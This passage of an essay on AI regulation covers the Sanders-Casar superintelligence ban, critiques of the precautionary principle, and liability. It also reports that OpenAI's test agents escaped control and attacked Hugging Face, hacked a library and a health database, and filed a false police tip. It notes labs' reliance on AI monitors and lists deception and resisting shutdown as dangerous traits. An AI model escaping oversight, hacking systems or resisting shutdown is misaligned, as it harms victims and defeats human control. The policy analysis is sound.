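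The statement is not binding, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be if Congress passed it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, and that lawmakers in Britain have a bill with a similar aim. The American bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the conditions for ending each are quite different.

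According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban covers AI that outthinks people at most kinds of task and AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader and included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Individuals who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

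No scientific finding would be enough to lift this ban; developers would need a new act of Congress. Even the super-strong version of the precautionary principle allows evidence to lift a restriction. The ban also doesn't meet the European Commission's condition that precautionary measures should be provisional. However good the evidence became, the burden would be on whoever wanted the ban lifted to assemble a majority, which weakens the possible defence that a legislature can always change its mind.

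The pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more. This threshold is almost the same as the European one, but reaching it leads to a notification in the European Union, whereas the bill would stop the work in the United States. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill leaves the department to set the standard of proof for approval.

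So the pause can end through administrative progress alone, without evidence that AI has become safer. A president who wanted AI to advance could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules, while a president or Congress hostile to AI could prolong it for years by leaving the department short of staff, without any new evidence of danger. A better condition would require something the pause is meant to achieve, such as tests that reliably detect dangerous abilities, and set a date by which Congress must vote on whether to continue it.

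Sanders had set an even looser condition in an earlier bill, introduced in March 2026, to halt the construction of AI data centres. The moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that ensured the "safety and prosperity of the American people" and expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress did nothing, the halt would continue, whereas the pause on advanced AI at least makes an agency responsible for ending it.

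The bill's most far-reaching provision may be its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading in a libertarian magazine, explains that these are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. According to Roll Call, they also include a system's abilities to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. The phrase "could lead to" sets a very low threshold of evidence, which would belong near the bottom of the scale that Bourguignon reproduces.

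Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use, and the sponsors' press release supports this. It described today's models as able to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and to automate research on smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. A November estimate by METR also supports it: Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because the company used AI in its research. A developer could therefore wait for the pause to end, obtain a charter and still be unable to use its model because the model was helping to design the next one. Its remaining option would be to remove that ability. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of some dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, but nobody yet knows how to make a model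 bad at AI research while keeping it good at programming.

Some likely allies oppose the bill because its ban is permanent. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, until there are much better ideas about regulating AI and keeping it under control, but he objects to a permanent ban and to the United States acting alone. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies have nevertheless endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

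Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. In the next Congress, Casar wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and he hopes some Republicans will support it. The current bill uses the term once without defining it, so the drafters of the new bill would first have to write a definition.

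## The objections of Castro, McLaughlin and Hemphill

Writers often cite Daniel Castro, Michael McLaughlin and Thomas Hemphill for the AI developers' case against precaution, though none of the three worked for an AI developer. Castro was a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), and McLaughlin a research assistant there, when they published their paper in February 2019. Hemphill, a management scholar at the University of Michigan-Flint, compared the precautionary principle with three rival approaches in *The innovation governance dilemma* (2020). The two texts probably became standard references because both compared the principle with named alternatives, and because Castro and McLaughlin listed ten harmful effects of the principle on AI before most people were discussing the subject.

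The ITIF paper acknowledges support from the Charles Koch Institute, founded by a libertarian industrialist. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, but not OpenAI. The list does not show who funded ITIF when the paper came out in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Nor does it show that ITIF speaks for AI companies, since the donors also include Walmart, Pfizer and Universal Music, which has sued Anthropic over song lyrics. The funding is a good reason to check the paper's claims, and enough time has passed to check several of them.

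### What the paper counts as precaution

Under Castro and McLaughlin's definition of the precautionary principle, anyone who proposes an innovation that may carry a risk of harming the public or the environment must prove that it will not do harm, and governments should limit its use until then. This definition excludes the weak version of the principle. Like the Wingspread Statement, it puts the burden of proof on the proposer, and the words "will not" raise the standard of proof nearly to Blackwelder's.

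They want governments to follow the innovation principle instead. They argue that because the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, governments should clear the way for them and add safeguards where necessary. In their view, markets, existing laws and lawsuits by injured people can usually deal with the risks, so governments should make new rules only where these are likely to fall short and the potential harm is more than minor.

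What is true of most innovations may not be true of a particular one. If 999 inventions each brought society $1 billion and one more caused $2 trillion of damage, nearly all would be beneficial, but society would still lose by allowing all 1,000. Castro and McLaughlin avoid this problem for nuclear power by making an exception, but they give no test for deciding which other technologies deserve one.

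They then list eleven policies that they consider precautionary and unwise:

| How the policy treats AI | Policies |
|---|---|
| Too dangerous to allow | Bans on autonomous weapons, government use of face recognition, self-driving cars and delivery robots |
| Too dangerous unless proven safe | A federal safety board for algorithms; permits to slow the arrival of self-driving trucks; special waivers for many drone flights |
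| Too dangerous without restrictions that they consider needless | Consent for face recognition; limits on testing and using self-driving cars; a duty to explain decisions; a right to human review |

Some of these policies are not precautionary even by the paper's own definition. In 2017 a taxi industry group asked New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years because it feared for its members' jobs. Proof that the cars were safe would not have satisfied it. The permits for trucks were likewise meant to slow job losses and raise money for displaced drivers. A company that scans faces without consent cannot excuse itself by proving that the scans are harmless, because the law protects people's right to refuse. Castro and McLaughlin may be right that some of these policies are bad, but that would not count against a principle about uncertain dangers. Their argument fits a complaint by Stirling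 (2016), a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, that critics often call precaution arbitrary or irrational while paying little attention to the form it takes in a given setting.

In two places the paper refutes only the super-strong version. It argues that self-driving cars should only have to be safer than human drivers, not 100 per cent safe, and that demanding perfection from face recognition amounts to banning it. Both points are correct, but a regulator who requires a manufacturer to show that its car is safer than a human driver is still applying the strong version, with a standard of proof that the manufacturer can meet.

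The paper's case against a federal safety board is better, because it applies to the strong version as well. Castro and McLaughlin argue that:

- agencies such as the FDA already oversee algorithms in their own fields;
- nobody can say clearly which algorithms are important enough to review;
- a board that reviewed how social media companies rank posts would give the government influence over what people read;
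- its existence would suggest to the public that algorithms are dangerous in themselves, when most of them do things like recommend films.

The objection about speech is serious for any licensing scheme that covers chatbots. The objection about existing agencies has become less convincing, since no American agency has broad oversight of general-purpose models.

Castro and McLaughlin also support a good deal of caution. They want minimum safety standards for self-driving cars, pilot programmes, and tests to make sure that police face recognition does not work much worse for some races than for others. The OECD likewise prefers setting conditions on use to simply allowing or banning it. The paper's position is therefore closer to moderate support for precaution than its rhetoric suggests.

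### The ten effects

The first two effects are slower, more expensive development and less innovation. New York made companies that tested self-driving cars pay for a police escort, and very little testing took place there. Software that learns may change so often that its developer would need repeated approval from the regulator, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. The paper's evidence on start-ups comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Restrictions on one technology can also hold up another. Researchers in Germany filmed motorways from drones to build simulations for testing self-driving cars, but drone rules in the United States made the method hard to copy there on a large scale.

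Castro and McLaughlin's next two objections are that precaution lowers the quality of AI and reduces its use. They argue that explainable systems are often less accurate because they have to use fewer variables and simpler methods. Their example is Deep Patient, a system trained on the records of 700,000 hospital patients. It predicted schizophrenia very well, but its developers could not easily tell why it made a particular prediction. They also argue that human review cancels the savings that make AI attractive. The company LawGeex gave five confidentiality agreements to 20 lawyers, who took 92 minutes on average and found 85 per cent of the risks. Its software took 26 seconds and found 94 per cent. But this was a vendor's test on five short contracts, so it is weak evidence about decisions where an error could lead to someone losing a job or a home.

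The effects on consumers are fewer products, higher prices and worse service. Google made an app that matches selfies to paintings but kept it out of Illinois and Texas because of their laws on face scans. Washington, D.C., required a licensed driver in every self-driving car, which shut out disabled people who could not qualify as drivers. On prices, the paper says that shoplifting costs American shops nearly $50 billion a year and that face recognition could reduce this. But in the article it cites, that sum covers both shoplifting and other fraud.

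The remaining effects, on society as a whole, are slower growth, fewer social benefits, and a weaker position against rivals such as China. The paper cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could raise the world's output by 14 per cent by 2030, and an estimate that self-driving cars could save the United States $900 billion a year in crash costs. These figures measure the technology's potential value, not how much of it any of the eleven policies would take away. A rule that delayed self-driving cars by a month would cost a small fraction of what a permanent ban would. Most of the mechanisms are plausible, but the paper does not show how large their effects would be.

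### How three of the claims have held up

The claim that making models explainable reduces their accuracy turned out to be true for some kinds of data but not others. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, that simple models often do as well as opaque ones on structured data such as ages and past convictions. A short rule that used only age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts used. Large neural networks are far better with images and ordinary language than any model a person can read and understand, so Castro and McLaughlin were largely right about those kinds of data.

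The legal duty to explain automated decisions has also proved lighter than they feared. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. The company that produced the score had to explain in plain terms how it had used her data to reach the result. It did not have to make every step of the calculation intelligible, but the court held that handing over a formula would not be enough.

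The paper's optimism about the safety of self-driving cars looks justified. Researchers at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving up to January 2025 with the record of human drivers in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. They work for the company, but the crash reports they used are public.

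The history of the restrictions is more mixed. Arizona imposed few requirements on companies, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. California required a new permit at each stage and did not allow paid driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco until August 2023. People in San Francisco therefore waited almost three years longer for what was probably a safer way to travel, the sort of loss the paper warns about. But California could also withdraw the permits. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a rival company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, while Waymo kept operating. Castro and McLaughlin had praised California's rules as more logical than New York's, although California also required companies to get permission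 first.

The paper's objections held up worst on face recognition. The paper accused privacy advocates of stoking fears of future mass surveillance. Less than a year later, in January 2020, the press revealed that Clearview AI had copied some three billion photographs from the internet so that its customers, many of them police forces, could identify strangers. In 2022, to settle a suit under the Illinois consent law, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

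The hoped-for benefits in shops also proved doubtful. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to spot repeat shoplifters, as the paper recommends. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The agency banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years, but not until December 2023, about three years after the company had stopped using it. The paper had cited as reassurance a government test in which just 0.2 per cent of searches failed. That figure measures how often a search missed a person who was in the database, not how often a system identified the wrong person.

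Illinois did amend its consent law on one point that Castro and McLaughlin had warned about, penalties out of all proportion to the injury. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that a company broke the law every time it scanned the same employee's finger without consent. White Castle, the defendant, estimated that it could owe up to $17 billion in damages. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to a single award.

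### Hemphill's four approaches

Hemphill reviews the attributes and weaknesses of the precautionary principle, responsible innovation, permissionless innovation and the innovation principle. He compares them using an affinity diagram, a management tool in which people write observations on separate cards and group those that seem alike.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer developed his position, permissionless innovation, at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In *Are Permissionless Innovation and Responsible Innovation Compatible* (2017), a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that campaigns against internet regulation, he defines it as allowing new inventions by default unless someone makes "a compelling case" that they will seriously harm society. In his view, any problems can be dealt with later. His definition reverses the Wingspread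 Statement's burden of proof and sets a high standard for anyone who wants a restriction.

Thierer's main argument is that people learn from trial and error. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that a precautionary default creates its own risks, because preventing experiments also prevents growth and improvements. This is a strong argument against rules that forbid research. But in *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), he went further and claimed that the precautionary principle ends all trial and error, even within regulatory agencies. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own 2017 post, which described precaution and permissionless innovation as general dispositions with many points between them. Staged release and supervised trials are also counterexamples, since they are precautionary measures that involve experimentation.

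Responsible innovation comes from European research policy. In its best-known account, published in 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten ask researchers to anticipate the effects of their work, examine their own assumptions, involve outsiders, and change course in response. They drew on a British project to test equipment for cooling the climate, which planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground. The water was harmless, but the funders made the test conditional on the approval of an independent panel. The panel wanted more public discussion first, and the researchers eventually cancelled the test, partly over a patent application. The episode shows that the approach can bring up objections a safety test would miss, and that an experiment can end without anyone finding it dangerous.

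The power-grid model from earlier, which is not Hemphill's example, shows how the four differ when the evidence is inconclusive:

| Approach | What happens to the model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary principle, strong version | It stays off the market until the developer shows that it is safe | The model may be harmless |
| Responsible innovation | The developer consults grid operators and others, and revises its plans | It gives no rule for when they disagree |
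| Permissionless innovation | The developer releases it, since three successes against one are not a compelling case | The compelling case may be a blackout |
| Innovation principle, weak form | The regulator may restrict it after counting the benefits lost | It does not fix how much those benefits weigh |

Hemphill's subtitle calls the other approaches "alternatives to the precautionary principle", but they are not all mutually exclusive. A developer can consult the public under any of the other three. Thierer himself, in a book chapter available from the Mercatus Center, argues that permissionless and responsible innovation are compatible and that existing practices already balance them. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir are more critical. In a white paper presented in Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they associate permissionless innovation with a libertarian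 agenda that treats regulation as the enemy, and point to social and democratic harms from lightly regulated AI. An affinity diagram can show which approaches resemble each other, but not which leads to fewer accidents or more useful inventions.

### Where the innovation principle came from

The milder innovation principle, a duty to assess a law's effects on innovation, began as a lobbying proposal. In 2013 the European Risk Forum, a Brussels group whose members included chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel companies, promoted it in a letter from twelve chief executives to the heads of the EU institutions. The member states' ministers endorsed it in May 2016. Think tanks outside the EU also took an interest. In *A British Innovation Principle*, written for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs in London, Hewson (2021) considered whether a British version should be binding.

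In 2018 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, accused the industries behind the innovation principle of wanting to weaken EU rules on chemicals and other hazards. The accusation was plausible. Several of the companies sold products that precautionary rules restrict, and a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes strong opposition to precaution from vested interests worried about short-term costs. The principle could still be sensible even if tobacco companies promote it for bad reasons.

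*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* gives the best defence of the idea. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* argues that the weak forms of both principles are compatible, because together they require only a full account of the costs of false alarms and missed harms. A little algebra shows why. Suppose *p* is the chance that a technology is harmful, *M* is the cost of permitting it if it is, and *F* is the cost of restricting it if it is not. Restriction is the better choice when

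*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed harm would cost $50 billion and a false alarm $2 billion, a regulator should restrict the technology once the chance of harm passes about 4 per cent. A regulator who ignores the cost of a false alarm will restrict it on the slightest suspicion, a mistake the weak innovation principle corrects. The weak precautionary principle corrects the mistake of ignoring the cost of a missed harm because the science is unfinished, which would lead a regulator never to restrict the technology. A careful regulator can therefore follow both principles.

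The agreement ends with the strong forms. A government that presumes innovation is good and waits for harm before acting treats *p* as roughly zero until then. Castro and McLaughlin accept some rules in advance, but they also write that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits." In a full accounting, a speculative concern can outweigh a concrete benefit if *M* is large enough.

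Weighing costs against benefits may also favour industry in practice, even under the weak form of the principle. A company can give lawmakers a precise estimate of what a rule would cost it, while the people who might suffer from an unknown danger can't estimate their losses. However, there is also nobody to lobby for inventions that were never made.

### Making companies pay afterwards

Governments that do not restrict AI in advance need another way to deal with the harm it causes. Castro and McLaughlin propose "algorithmic accountability", under which a regulator would ask whether an algorithm injured consumers, whether its operator had adequate controls, and whether the operator remedied the harm. Penalties would rise with the operator's negligence and the severity of the harm. Regulators would not have to predict harm before it occurred. Companies know their own systems best, and a company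 that expects to pay for damage will look for the cheapest way to prevent it.

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack illustrates how this works for a frontier developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026, about four months after the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's rights. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be unpredictable, tested them in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's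 reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Tying penalties to harm is a problem in the case of the July attack, which did little lasting damage and mattered mainly as a warning of worse. Castro and McLaughlin thought an amusement park that took a boy's thumbprint without written consent should pay little or nothing, because nobody suffered actual harm. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would owe little for the attack. California's unfair competition law could also produce a small penalty, because it allows at most $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted another way, for example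 by the number of customers misled.

A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a 1 in 100 risk of causing $50 billion of damage, and could spend $100 million to cut the risk to 1 in 1,000. The safeguard would prevent $450 million of damage on average, so it is worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose no more than its $2 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $18 million on average, and it would do better financially to take the risk. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $11 billion to lose.

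Clearview, for example, could not afford to compensate the people whose faces it had collected. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave them a claim to 23 per cent of the company's value, so they now benefit if Clearview does well. Governments can require developers to carry insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power plants. Insurers may then demand safeguards before anything goes wrong, but they need some way to price the risk. Compulsory insurance is also a condition that developers must meet in advance.

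Liability can deter irreversible harm but cannot repair it, and it cannot deter a company that expects nobody to be left to sue or thinks the disaster impossible. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk it ran. The Hugging Face attack looks like a good candidate for such damages. But a judge would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is the kind of speculation Castro and McLaughlin wanted to keep out of regulation.

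Liability also requires someone to show who caused the harm. That was easier for this attack because the victim was a technology company that noticed it, and OpenAI had the records. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Other victims may never find out what happened. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profits filed against five AI companies, lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A library that found an intruder in its system would not normally suspect a model being tested by a company it had no dealings with.

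California has removed one obstacle by barring defendants, since January 2026, from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. Foreseeability is central to ordinary negligence law, and Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If he is right, OpenAI could have prevented it with known measures. If a future disaster is unforeseeable, however, a negligence claim may fail and leave the victims to bear the loss. Strict liability would close that gap because it does not depend on fault. Florida made such a claim when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

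OpenAI's defence that its rivals have the same problem would not necessarily help it in a negligence case. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them. In 1932, an American court found tugboat owners at fault for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried them.

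Castro and McLaughlin would also hold operators rather than developers responsible, because operators choose how to use an algorithm. This makes sense for a bank that rejects loan applicants. It does not help when the fault lies in the model, which thousands of operators may rent and none of them can inspect or retrain. In the July case, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so nobody has to choose between them, but in the next case the operator may be a customer.

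Even a perfect liability system might act too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can still change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is difficult. A lawsuit over a model may take years, and the developer will have replaced the model several times before the verdict.

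Perhaps for that reason, California is asking the court for money and for an order that OpenAI change how it develops and tests its models. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes these changes as the purpose of the suit. If the state wins, a judge will set safety rules for future tests. Those rules would in effect be precautionary, and they would bind only OpenAI while its competitors waited to learn what they were.

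## Whether the principle contradicts itself

Castro and McLaughlin object mainly to the losses precaution causes. Cass Sunstein has a more basic objection. He thinks nobody can follow a strict precautionary principle, because it forbids every option, including the precaution itself.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reads the principle as requiring regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however costly the regulation. He allows that the danger must meet a minimum threshold of scientific plausibility, but a low one. But regulation can also endanger health, safety or the environment, and when it does, the principle forbids the regulation too.

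Precaution can deprive people of a benefit they need. Long testing protects patients from bad medicines, but other patients die waiting for good ones. Regulation can also push people towards something worse, as when a country bans nuclear power and burns more coal. In 2001 American officials debated whether to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as 5 or more than 100 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency pointed out that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and their customers had to dig wells with even worse water.

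A strict precautionary principle can also contradict itself when applied to AI. Suppose a developer has a model that finds security flaws in the software of hospital equipment. If the developer releases it, criminals may use it to shut down a hospital. If a regulator keeps it off the market, flaws that hospitals could have repaired stay open until a criminal finds them some other way. Both threats are plausible and nobody has measured either, so a strict rule against plausible threats to health forbids both the release and the ban. It also forbids a compromise such as giving access only to the large equipment makers, because small clinics would stay exposed and a thief might still copy the model.

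Sunstein argues that so many people think the principle tells them what to do because they look at only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. An attack on a hospital by someone using a new AI model would be widely reported, but a security flaw that went unfixed because the model was unavailable would not.

The objection applies only to strong versions of the principle. Sunstein calls the weak versions "unobjectionable and important", and thinks they are useful against people who demand certainty before spending anything. In a 1998 poll, for example, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure there was a problem. Sunstein also finds the European Commission's 2000 guidance generally sensible. Citing him against a law that only requires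 tests and incident reports therefore misapplies his argument.

### Steel's test of consistency

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), describes the objection as a dilemma. Critics say the weak version is trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before acting, and the strong version is incoherent. Steel defends the principle but thinks most of the usual defences fail.

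One way to avoid the contradiction is to ignore dangers that fall below a minimum of evidence. This does not help when the dangers of a ban are also above the minimum. Per Sandin proposed judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. By this standard, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, regardless of how the drugs affect the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to leave a serious and plausible side effect out of the decision. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm is weightier than the duty to help. But passing a regulation is an act, so if the regulation kills people, the government has caused harm.

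A lawyer might add that the Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity", and that a ban is not an activity. This reading formally removes the contradiction, but it gives no weight to deaths caused by delay. It is also hard to reconcile with the statement's own requirement to examine every alternative.

Steel's solution is to require that precautions be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. He allows for different versions of the principle, each a rule of the form "if there is this much evidence of this kind of harm, take this measure". A precaution is consistent if the version that justifies it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions. Steel lets people choose different versions for different problems, as long as they do not use uncertainty as an excuse for endless delay.

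He illustrates this with climate change. A rule to restrict any activity that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe would apply to greenhouse gas emissions, since they could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050. That is expensive but not catastrophic, so the rule that recommends the tax does not also forbid it.

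The results for AI are mixed:

| Rule | Proposed restriction | Does the rule also forbid the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Bar any plausible threat to health | Ban the model that finds flaws in hospital software | Yes, because unrepaired flaws threaten patients |
| Bar any plausible route to catastrophe | Stop public downloads of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but let vetted laboratories use it | Probably not |
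| Bar any plausible route to catastrophe | Halt the training of frontier models | Yes, if it is plausible that a dictatorship would ignore the halt and take over |

The first rule is close to the Wingspread Statement. It fails as a general policy even under Steel's test, though restrictions that threaten nobody's health, such as a quick identity check on people who want to use the hospital model, would still be permissible. The second case shows that a strong version of the principle can be coherent if it is limited to catastrophes and the precaution is narrow. In the third, a supporter of the halt could demand evidence that a danger is more than plausible and argue that only the danger from training meets that standard. That may be right, but it is a claim about evidence, and the principle cannot settle it.

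A strong version of the principle that passes Steel's test also gives part of the burden of proof back to the regulator. Under the Wingspread Statement, that burden is entirely on the developer. But if a restriction has to satisfy the same rule as the product, the regulator must show that the restriction is not itself a threat of the kind the rule covers.

Neil Manson, who compared arguments from possible catastrophe to Pascal's wager, reviewed Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He objects that Steel never defines "catastrophe", a term the second row of the table depends on, and doesn't explain how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Manson also fears that Steel counts the same danger two or three times, because Steel wants scientists, governments and regulators each to lean towards caution. If testers doubled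 their estimate of a risk to be safe, the government told its agency to double it again, and the agency's own rule doubled it once more, a risk of 1 in 800 would be treated as 1 in 100.

### Two cautious rules that disagree

A regulator can also escape the paralysis by comparing options. A regulator who follows maximin, the rule Gardiner defended under certain conditions, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Since maximin ranks the options, it cannot forbid all of them. An article in Lawfare describes AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for this approach.

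Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, agrees that maximin can be rational when nobody can assign probabilities, but he warns that removing the worst case may be very expensive, sacrifice large benefits or create new risks of unknown size. In one of his examples, a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in the best case and lose $10 million in the worst. Under maximin, regulators would ban it, although $10 million may be a small price for a chance at $2 billion. He suggests asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people give up to avoid it. Regulators can often answer both questions without probabilities.

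Minimax regret is a cautious alternative to maximin. Under this rule, people choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what they got and the best they could have had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the difference between the two rules with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink there. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

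| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Under minimax regret, the right choice is to add the iron, because doing so can turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 worse than adding it. Scholars have proposed each rule as the meaning of the precautionary principle. Steel comments that the principle can't be identical to two rules that contradict each other, so "be cautious" is not an instruction until someone specifies which rule it stands for.

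### Peterson's theorem

Sunstein argued from examples, but the philosopher Martin Peterson wanted a proof. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, presents two theorems and concludes that no version of the principle is a reasonable guide to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here means any outcome beyond some cut-off of badness. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more general theorem, which shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

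- **Precaution.** If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, choose the other. This applies only if the danger is not negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs.** If a mediocre outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance.** Do not prefer an act if another act turns out at least as well whatever the facts are.
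- **Order.** Preferences cover every pair of acts and never run in a circle.

The full proof needs all four conditions, but the main conflict is between the first two. Suppose the developer of the hospital model can offer a very useful version or a less useful one that is less likely to cause a disaster. Under the condition on trade-offs, some reduction in the danger would make the two versions equally valuable. Under the condition on precaution, a large enough reduction makes the safer version better, however much less useful it is. If the reduction that makes the versions equally valuable is also large enough to make the safer one better, the two conditions contradict each other.

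Boyer-Kassem accepts the theorem's logic but rejects three of its assumptions. The theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, but people often want precaution because they cannot write one. For example, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer among the possible effects of the gases used in refrigerators. He also rejects the condition on trade-offs, because the idea behind precaution is that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh. Finally, he thinks that Peterson has misstated the principle by comparing only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. An act with a 3 per cent chance of one disaster could then look worse than an act with ten possible disasters, each with a 2 per cent chance.

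In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) stood by his conclusion and noted that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the proof. Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

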